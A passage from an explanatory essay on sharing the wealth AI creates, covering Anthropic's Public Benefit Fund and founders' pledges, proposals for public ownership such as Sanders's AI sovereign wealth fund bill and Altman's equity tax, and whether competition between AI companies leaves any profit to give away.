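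The same flexibility would let the fund pay for politics in ways a private foundation may not. Anthropic promised in the announcement that none of the fund's shares will go to lobbying or political giving, but it did not repeat the promise in the prospectus. The company has other money for politics, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

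Anthropic also plans to publish a report on its progress towards its public mission. If the report listed every recipient, the amount each received and who chose them, it would cover most of what a foundation has to disclose. But Anthropic could stop publishing it at any time.

### A total that changes every day

All these gifts are Anthropic shares, so estimates of their value go out of date within hours. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed that day at $97.17, and ended the third day of trading at $87.64. Canelakes reports that TechCrunch valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match at $156 billion when the price was about $95. That figure excludes the founders' pledge.

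| Share price | Fund | Employees and match | Founders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (listing price) | $70 billion | $66 billion | $112 billion | $248 billion |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $74 billion | $70 billion | $118 billion | $262 billion |
| $95.00 (early on 19 November) | $80 billion | $76 billion | $128 billion | $284 billion |

The promises cover about 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their total value by about $3 billion. Between the first day's close and the third day's, that total fell by about $28 billion, more than the OpenAI Foundation's entire $25 billion commitment.

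These totals also assume that charities could sell the shares at the market price. Three billion shares is about three times as many as investors bought in the listing, the largest in history, so charities would probably need many years to sell them.

Most of the shares cannot be sold or given away yet. Companies that list on the stock market usually make insiders agree not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up, to avoid flooding the market. At Anthropic, the lock-up for most holders lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner after the company reports its first-quarter results. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* notes that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs, although a portion could become available after about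 180 days. Anthropic has given no timetable for the Public Benefit Fund.

In the meantime, the company is making smaller gifts from other money:

- $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market.
- $150 million for Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help them use AI.
- $50 million through 2027 for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes.

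The labour fund is the most relevant to the larger plans. When Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, it cited the $200 million labour fund as a step it had already taken and added that "bolder approaches may be needed", given how fast AI is advancing. The $200 million could pay for a lot of economic research, but it would do little to replace lost wages. Divided among a million people who had lost their jobs, it would come to $200 per person. Divided the same way, the shares in the Public Benefit Fund would be worth about $74,000 per person at the price on 23 November.

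### Why the founders say they are giving

Anthropic says its founders made their pledge when they started the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasons in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) quotes his warning about wealth concentration "that will break society". Amodei noted that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion was already larger than John D. Rockefeller's at its height, even though most of AI's economic effect was still to come. He expected AI to create personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and feared the political influence that would come with them.

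He concluded that wealthy people have an obligation to help, and criticised those in the technology industry who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He did not think giving would be enough in the long run. He expects AI to be able to do everything eventually, and hopes it can by then help people redesign markets to work for everyone. Donations and other measures are meant to get society through the period before that.

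The pledge fits the argument about money reasonably well. At the listing price, each founder owned about $20 billion of shares and would keep about $4 billion after giving away 80%. That is still an enormous fortune, but it is unlikely to distort a country's politics the way a trillion dollars could.

It fits his argument about power less well. In a passage quoted by the blogger cyanbane, Amodei wrote that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Fortune (2026) reports that a few weeks later he said he was uncomfortable with how much power AI companies had gained "almost overnight, almost by accident". Yet the founders would keep their votes after almost any donation. They can argue that outside investors would otherwise push Anthropic to put profit ahead of safety. That is a serious reason, but the Omegas gave the same one for keeping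 their companies private.

### Discretion and favourite causes

Many objections to Anthropic's plans concern how much it leaves to its own judgement. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts point out that the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". The fund has not faced that test, because setting shares aside in a subsidiary has so far cost Anthropic's investors nothing.

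Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At the price on 23 November, the fund's shares would come to a little over $200 for each American, or about $9 for each person in the world. Giving them away would remove the discretion over how the money is used, which would stop anyone from favouring a pet cause but also from directing the money to a vaccine or a research programme.

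The donors' preferences are also likely to shape where the money goes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes many links between Anthropic's staff and effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where a dollar does the most good. Its supporters often fund malaria prevention, animal welfare and AI safety. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, but Transformer expects it to heavily influence employees' giving.

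Donations to AI safety nonprofits raise more conflicts of interest than donations for malaria nets, whose recipients have no say over Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, has acknowledged that employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. The OpenAI Foundation's grants to testers create the same conflict. Donors may also sincerely prefer reviewers who share the company's outlook. Groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, will probably receive little. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives to avoid conflicts of interest, but several other safety nonprofits have published no policy on donations from AI companies' employees.

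The philosopher Leif Wenar is a harsh critic of effective altruism, but he trusts Anthropic's employees to honour most of their pledges. He would like them to spend the money on improving their own industry because he thinks they understand it better than they understand poverty abroad. He may be right about that, but his suggestion would also send more money to the organisations where the conflicts of interest are worst, so it would work best if the donors gave up any say over which reviewers received it.

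## Public ownership: wealth funds and dividends paid by AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic decide for themselves who benefits from the shares they have set aside. Public ownership would give that decision to lawmakers, and companies couldn't opt out. OpenAI's chief executive proposed such a scheme in March 2021, more than a year before the company released ChatGPT.

### Altman's tax in shares

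In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) predicted that AI would take over more and more of people's work and that most wealth would come from companies and land. He proposed taxing companies and land instead of wages. Each year, companies above a certain size would give an American Equity Fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and money to every citizen over 18.

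Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade, and the arithmetic is right. He valued US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years but that the tax would reduce their value by 15%. That leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on this would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, with about $8,500 in shares and the rest in cash.

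Under this tax, an investor's stake in a company would shrink by 2.5% a year, halving in about 27 years. The fund would keep passing the shares on to citizens, so the government would not build up a large block of votes.

Altman preferred a tax in shares because companies can disguise their profits, delay them or move them abroad. Unlike the Windfall Clause, the tax would also collect from companies that have yet to make a profit. Because it applies to all large companies, it would still raise money if most of the gains from AI went to the banks and drug companies that use AI.

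He also recognized that companies might pay cash to their shareholders instead of investing it, or stay private to avoid the tax. Voters might keep raising the rate, so he suggested a constitutional amendment to limit it. He proposed introducing the tax gradually, with the full 2.5% rate applying only once the economy had grown by half.

Altman has since become less keen on cash. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that he now favours "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed payment.

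### Half of every large AI company

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill would create a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, and give it half of the shares in every large American AI company. It would do this at once, whereas Altman's tax would have taken decades to transfer half of a company.

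The bill would apply to companies whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. AI business includes data centres, AI chips, advanced robots, and models whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest.

*An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, illustrates the transfer with a company that has 100 shares. The company would create 100 more and give them to the Treasury, so somebody who owned 10 of the original shares would own 5% of the company instead of 10%. Sanders may be calling the transfer a tax to avoid paying shareholders the compensation that the US Constitution requires when the government takes private property. The courts would probably have to decide whether it is a tax.

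The company would have to match every class of share. At OpenAI, this would apparently include the Class N shares, so the Foundation would have to share with the government its power to appoint the company's directors. If the Foundation still owned 26% of the company, its stake would fall to 13%.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, bases its $7 trillion estimate on June's valuations and projects that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each for some 343 million people. A $7 trillion fund requires companies worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth less than $2 trillion at the time, so most of the value would have to come from chipmakers, data centre owners and the AI divisions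 of larger companies.

However, the bill doesn't guarantee anyone $1,000. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing, so Congress could spend it all on services and send no cheques.

### Where the 5% would come from

The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend on their half of the shares. For the fund to get $350 billion a year, the companies would therefore have to pay out $700 billion, and at least one of them, OpenAI, is still losing money.

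Even profitable technology companies pay small dividends. Cameron (2026) argues in the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism* that they normally reinvest their profits, and that Sanders's 5% dividend rate is about ten times the usual rate on technology shares. At the usual rate, each American would receive about $100 a year.

When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies stayed unprofitable, he said, "We will see what happens," according to *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026). He added that the public could not lose money because it would get the shares for free. The public would have no investment to lose, but households that had come to rely on the dividends could still lose that income.

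The fund could also sell some shares, but Cameron objects that it would then give up the votes that let it influence the companies. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. A shareholder with 30% still has a lot of influence, so raising money this way would reduce the fund's control, but only gradually. Finding buyers might be a bigger problem, because the fund would have to sell $350 billion of shares a year, more than three times what investors paid in Anthropic's record listing.

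### Seven commissioners with half the votes

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They could not own shares in the companies, and would have to wait five years after leaving the commission before working for one. They would have to publish all their votes at least quarterly.

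With exactly half the votes, the fund could block anything that needed a majority, but it would need votes from other shareholders to pass anything. This veto is a large part of what Sanders wants. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he said that AI executives dislike the idea of the public being able to "say no to some of their harmful projects".

The commission would also put as many representatives as it could on each company's board. They would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition between AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of the company's profits, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The goals don't include making money for the public, so a commission that pursued them might well make the cheques smaller.

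Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors in June. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to become law under Republicans. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The public seems much keener than Congress. In a Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a public fund, and 64% did when the question mentioned Sanders (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). This is only one poll, taken before the AI companies had spent much money campaigning against the idea.

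### What the companies and the president want

Sanders's bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. This overstates their support. Musk has called for cheques from the federal government, which would not require a fund, and neither company has endorsed anything close to a 50% transfer.

In a twelve-page paper in April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and on lasting profits from AI. But it left governments and AI companies to work out who would pay for the fund, which is the hardest part to agree on. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June the company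 had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers for grants of up to $100,000.

When Altman met Sanders that month, he agreed that the public should own part of the AI companies but rejected 50%. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a July Financial Times report that Altman had floated a 5% stake in each leading company. Two years of the tax he proposed in 2021 would have transferred about as much. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5% would be worth $43 billion, enough for a single payment of about $125 to each American. The offer is in doubt, because Cameron cites a later Washington Sun report that Altman had privately rejected such a plan.

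Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts more emphasis on taxes. He argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that many people will need long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggests that governments could pay for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone their own investments.

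Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published at the same time, links its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, existing capital accounts would open to more people and could hold more than index funds, which could give savers a direct stake in AI companies. At 10%, the priority would be unemployment insurance. Anthropic would consider sovereign wealth funds and other ways of sharing company stock only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. The rate was 4.3% at the time, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026).

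Waiting for mass unemployment would make more sense for a tax than for a transfer of shares. A government can start a tax late and still collect part of each year's income from then on. But if it waits that long to acquire shares, most of the rise in their value may already have gone to private owners. Huang and Manning warn that those owners may also be harder to overrule by then.

President Donald Trump has acquired more company shares for the government than any of these proposals has so far, though none in OpenAI or Anthropic. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals for shares or rights to shares in his second term, costing about $30 billion. The government's largest investment in a chipmaker was $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel in August 2025. The value of that stake rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion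 within weeks. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, support public ownership but complain that the public had almost no say in these deals.

In June 2026 Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and that it would make the public "very rich". Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism for this existed. Munis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting any shares into a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. If 5% of OpenAI went to the country's roughly 73 million children, each would get a little under $600. The children would own the stock, and the government would have no block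 of votes.

Trump was still undecided in October, when TIME asked him about taking a stake in AI companies. "I might," he said. "Maybe I could do that." None of these American proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### How Alaska and Norway invest their oil money

Sanders points to Alaska and Norway as evidence that a public fund can work. Alaska owns much of its oil, and companies pay the state a royalty on what they extract. Since 1976 the state's constitution has required at least a quarter of these royalties, and of similar payments for other minerals, to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund buys shares, bonds and property around the world, and the state may withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year.

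Alaskans get a cheque from the state's wealth fund every year, but the amount depends heavily on what legislators want to spend elsewhere. Sanders's official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund at more than $89 billion. A 5% annual withdrawal would be about $6,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was only $1,000 because legislators spend most of the withdrawal on public services. The 2022 dividend was $3,284.

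Norway taxes oil companies heavily, owns stakes in oil and gas fields, and puts the proceeds into a fund that invests only abroad. The government aims to spend no more than about 3% of the fund a year, and does so through its ordinary budget rather than by sending people cheques. Zuckerman (2026) reports in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the fund, which dates from 1990, now holds well over $2 trillion and owns more than 2% of all European shares.

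| Fund | Source of the money | What it owns | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Oil and mineral royalties | Shares, bonds and property worldwide | About $120,000 |
| Norway | Oil taxes and state-owned stakes in fields | Mostly shares in thousands of foreign companies | More than $390,000 |
| Sanders's proposal | New shares in AI companies | The same shares | About $20,000 |

The main difference is that oil brings in cash. Alaska collects its royalty when a company extracts and sells the oil, even if that company loses money that year, and the fund can then invest in assets unrelated to oil. If the oil price collapses, the fund keeps what it has already bought. Sanders's fund would start with no cash and own only AI shares, which are a claim on profits that may never come. If investors lost faith in AI, both the fund and the cheques would shrink. OpenAI's more diversified fund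 would be closer to Norway's, but it would still need a source of money.

The state also has much more control over oil, which stays under Alaska however much the state charges for it. Much of an AI company's value depends on researchers who can resign and investors who can put their money elsewhere. Under the bill, a company that moved abroad would generally still have to pay if it kept most of its owners or its American management. But the bill could not stop its researchers from starting a new company in another country.

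Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained their models on books, songs, computer code and conversations from hundreds of millions of people. This is a good reason to give the public a share, but it doesn't explain why that share should be half. Unlike Alaska's oil, which was already in the ground, AI had to be invented, and the companies spent a great deal on chips and research.

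Zuckerman also mentions the common objection that wealth funds normally invest a surplus, while the US government runs a deficit and would have to borrow. That is a fair criticism of buying shares, as the government did with Intel, but it has less force against Sanders's plan, because the fund would not pay for its shares.

### When the state profits from what it regulates

Some critics on the left also worry about the incentives. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* is sympathetic to the bill but warns that it would tie taxpayers to the success of companies that displace workers and use huge amounts of electricity. Suppose a regulator wanted to delay a dangerous model, and the delay would cut AI companies' value by 10%. The fund would lose $700 billion, and if Congress were paying out the full 5%, everyone's cheque would fall by about $100. A government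 that had promised voters the money would be tempted to let the model go ahead.

Zuckerman suspects AI companies might welcome a government shareholder as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. The American Action Forum expects them to use the government's board seat to lobby for rules that keep out new rivals, or to gain an advantage in winning government contracts.

The US government in effect already has a stake in every profitable company, since it taxes corporate profits at 21%. Wilkins and Tucker add that European governments own parts of companies such as Volkswagen and Renault. Volkswagen is a mixed precedent. The German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of its votes, and American regulators were the ones who exposed the company's cheating on diesel emissions tests. Germany might have missed the fraud even without the state's stake, but the case is a good reason to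 keep safety regulators well separated from the fund's managers.

American Action Forum fears that governments would use the fund's votes for political ends, and that directors from outside government would give in for fear of retaliation. It also points out that US law bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, because the companies might stop competing. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from coordinating rival companies, but the commission's representatives would sit on all of their boards and pursue the same five goals, so it would be hard to tell whether they were coordinating the companies or had independently reached the same decisions.

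Publishing the votes and limiting how many commissioners can come from one party would both help. It would be simpler to give the fund non-voting shares. The public would still receive any dividends, and the government would have to regulate AI through ordinary laws. But Sanders would lose the veto, and a future Congress might never pass those laws.

### The cost to investment

R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that AI companies have no profits to share and that the tax would take money they need for research. It mistakenly says the tax falls on their gross receipts. Receipts only determine which companies have to pay, and a company that paid in new shares would have as much cash as before.

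The bill could still seriously damage investment, because the fund would get half of any shares a company issued later. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the first transfer, with the fund and private shareholders each owning half. If it sells $20 billion of new shares to build a data centre, it must also give the fund an equal number of shares for nothing.

If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $220 billion. The fund owns half, or $110 billion, and the new investors own the $20 billion stake they paid for. That leaves $90 billion for the original private shareholders, who have lost $10 billion. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $40 billion, twice its cost. They would therefore have good reason to vote against any investment worth less than twice its cost.

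This wouldn't happen if the company paid for the data centre out of its profits, because the fund would then bear half the cost. But AI developers rely heavily on new investors, and they pay staff partly in shares, which they would also have to match. The bill would be much less harmful if the fund's stake could shrink when a company sold new shares, as any other shareholder's does. Altman's yearly tax would also discourage investment, but he wanted to keep the rate well below companies' average growth.

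### People outside the United States

Sanders's bill says that wealth from AI "must benefit humanity" but would spend the money only on people in the United States. If AI is a public resource because so many people's writing and art went into it, a novelist in Nigeria has much the same claim as one in Vermont. Divided among everyone in the world, the $350 billion would come to about $43 each.

An American senator would have trouble persuading voters to send most of the money abroad. The fund Altman proposed in 2021 would also have paid only American citizens. OpenAI's 2026 paper also focuses on the United States, though it says that solutions "must ultimately be global".

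Nick Bostrom's 2025 paper on "open global investment" proposes leaving AI development to companies, under government rules, and encouraging people and institutions worldwide to buy their shares. The host government would promise not to seize the companies or their profits. Foreign shareholders would then gain if AI succeeded, and their governments would have less reason to fear being left with nothing. Bostrom calls the model imperfect but thinks it is more inclusive and practical than a government project like the Manhattan Project.

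The idea remains an academic proposal, though Anthropic's listing has made one part of it easier, since many foreigners can now buy the company's shares through a broker. It conflicts with Sanders's bill, which would halve the stakes of all investors, including foreign ones. It also gives people only what they can afford to buy. Norway's oil fund can invest in AI companies on behalf of every Norwegian, but the poorest countries have no spare money to do the same.

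## Whether competition would leave a surplus to give away

Public funds, foundations and founders who own AI shares all depend on the companies earning more than they spend, or at least persuading investors that one day they will. If rivals keep undercutting each other, there may be little profit for anyone to give away or tax.

### Hanson's doubts about a runaway team

Robin Hanson doubted the Omegas' huge lead when he reviewed *Life 3.0* in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (Overcoming Bias, 2017; "foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself explosively). He argued that technology has mostly improved gradually and that teams have usually been only modestly ahead of their rivals.

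Hanson thinks a lead as large as the Omegas' would require a simple, general design for intelligence that one team finds and keeps secret. A program with this design would first become better at thinking in general, then learn any particular skill from modest amounts of data and hardware. People don't learn this way; students mostly pick up specific skills, and many struggle to apply what they learned in a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. The closest historical parallel Hanson can find is early humans gaining the general ability to talk, reason and copy each other, and they needed roughly a million years to take over the planet.

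Hanson also finds little in Tegmark's book to show that AI will be different. Tegmark reasons that if a team suddenly grew much faster than the others and kept its method secret for long enough, nobody could catch up. Hanson replies that this does very little to show how likely any team is to find such a method. Tegmark also cites a long historical trend towards coordination over greater distances, but a slow trend is poor evidence that one AI system will soon run the world.

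The disagreement is partly about how many parts intelligence has. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that if a few lines of code can describe a fully general learning method, a single project could probably improve itself and pull ahead. Hanson is right only if AI is a collection of many specialised systems and small improvements.

Events since 2017 have favoured Tegmark on this point. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes modern AI as mostly the product of one fairly simple process, in which a company trains a model to predict a very large body of text and then draws out its abilities. The resulting models can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. But the basic method is not secret, and it requires enormous amounts of data and hardware, so several companies have been using it at once. Hanson's expectation of modest leads has held up much better than his doubts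 about a general method.

### How little innovators usually keep

Even a team with a real lead may not get very rich from it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations had created since 1948. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

He reached this figure by estimating that innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and that their share then shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals catch up. After five years they keep about 2.3%, and after ten years about 0.75%, while customers may go on benefiting for decades. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) makes separate estimates for major industries and comes to the same conclusion. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would be rich only until others learned it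 too and gold became cheap.

Suppose AI adds 10% to gross world product, or about $12 trillion a year. If AI companies kept 2.2% of that, they would earn a total of $264 billion a year, and everyone else would gain more than $11.7 trillion. A single company that earned the whole $264 billion would owe only about $1.3 billion under the Windfall Clause's illustrative schedule. AI would have to add about $100 trillion a year, nearly doubling the world economy, for one company's profit to reach 1% of gross world product, the level at which O'Keefe and colleagues start to call it a windfall.

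This calculation is rough because it applies a lifetime average to a single year. The average also covers thousands of ordinary innovations, and some companies have done far better because rivals could not copy them. A first mover in AI might escape the yearly erosion if its lead kept growing. But even if AI companies kept the full 7% forever, they would earn $840 billion a year from the $12 trillion gain, or less than 1% of gross world product.

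### Growth that feeds on itself

Those who expect a much larger surplus think AI will differ from earlier innovations because each system helps its owner build the next one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, extends this reasoning from AI research to whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can use its output to build more machines that produce more output, and its growth speeds up as its economy gets bigger.

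Forethought illustrates this with a simple equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The table shows what happens if the leader starts with an output of 2, the follower starts with 1, and *k* is 0.05.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
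|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |

With ordinary growth at the same percentage rate, the leader's share would stay at 67%. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 10, so it can only describe the period before the economy runs short of some resource.

The equation also assumes that countries don't trade. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so a leader with less than half of world output could not outgrow all the others together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%.

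Forethought takes copying more seriously than the other objections it considers. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can imitate it. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, along with one graph, made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the answers of a model they buy access to, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

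Selling AI abroad would also spread the benefits. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so the most profitable use of an American AI system might be showing workers in German factories how to build better machines. The German firms could keep most of the gain if several AI companies competed for their business, but a company that alone had AI that good could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain.

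Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and buildings. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, far more than any company could buy. But if a company acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories that could double their own number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

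Monthly doubling is an extreme assumption. Forethought estimates about one doubling a year just after AI matches people, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. The article's author later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI would first improve greatly through software alone. Forethought still considers the company scenario unlikely, though "surprisingly plausible".

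### What a short lead has to become

A lead of a few months can become permanent only if being ahead keeps accelerating the leader's research. A single jump in speed would not be enough, since rivals could make the same jump later. The leader must also use those months to gain a lasting asset, and Forethought's most dramatic example is space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed the rest first might stay ahead forever.

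Copying also has to be slow for a surplus to last. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter expects leaks to become much rarer once AI systems do all the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

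That may be true of secrets inside a laboratory, but rivals can also learn from what the leader sells. A company could avoid this by keeping its best model for its own research and selling an older one. It would then lose the income from its best model while still paying for the computers that run it. The Omegas could keep Prometheus to themselves because they had no large debts or contracts. A company that owes its suppliers tens of billions of dollars a year has much less freedom to do so.

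### Prices and open-weight models

In 2026, rivals have been catching up quickly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. One open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led for long.

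Prices have fallen accordingly. The investment research company Morningstar calculates that the cost of processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance has fallen 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents now. In July OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80%, and in September Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20%. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models "may narrow".

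A 97% price cut, from $17 to 50 cents, doesn't reduce revenue if customers buy at least 34 times as much. Many customers also switch to newer, more expensive models when they come out. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks even another 90% cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace.

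Customers also still pay extra for the models they like best. On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to various AI models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic, which handled less than half of the text, received nearly two-thirds of the money, so its customers paid at least about twice as much for the same amount of text as everyone else. Vercel's users are developers, who may care about quality more than other customers do, but this is good evidence that a company can earn rent from a lead of a few months.

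A company that profits from a lead over its rivals has to regain that lead with each new model. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and brings in $1.5 billion a month above its running costs until a rival matches it. A four-month lead would bring in $6 billion, leaving a surplus of $1 billion, but a three-month lead would result in a loss of $500 million. Giving away a surplus would be risky, because the company might need it to pay for next year's model.

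### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results for July to September 2026 show little surplus so far. Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from documents it had shared with investors, as reported in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

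| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09 |

The comparison is only approximate. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes that the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. According to Interfax-Ukraine, OpenAI's loss also excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay. Including it would bring the loss to $13.5 billion.

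Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million after taking a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching scheme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Without that charge, it would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It had made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the previous quarter.

Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accountants count that increase as a loss. Anthropic did not spend the $94 billion. Its older shareholders bore the cost by owning a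 smaller part of the company than they otherwise would have.

OpenAI is much further from having a surplus. Reuters (2026), citing a report in The Information, says OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026 and $40 billion more in 2027. The company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Even if it meets that ambitious target, it will need tens of billions of dollars in outside funding.

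Both companies spend most heavily on computing, and Anthropic has promised to keep doing so for years. Its purchase commitments and leases come to $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same pace. Anthropic had enough to cover this at the end of September, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. If growth slowed sharply, the company would have to pay these costs with money it might otherwise have given away.

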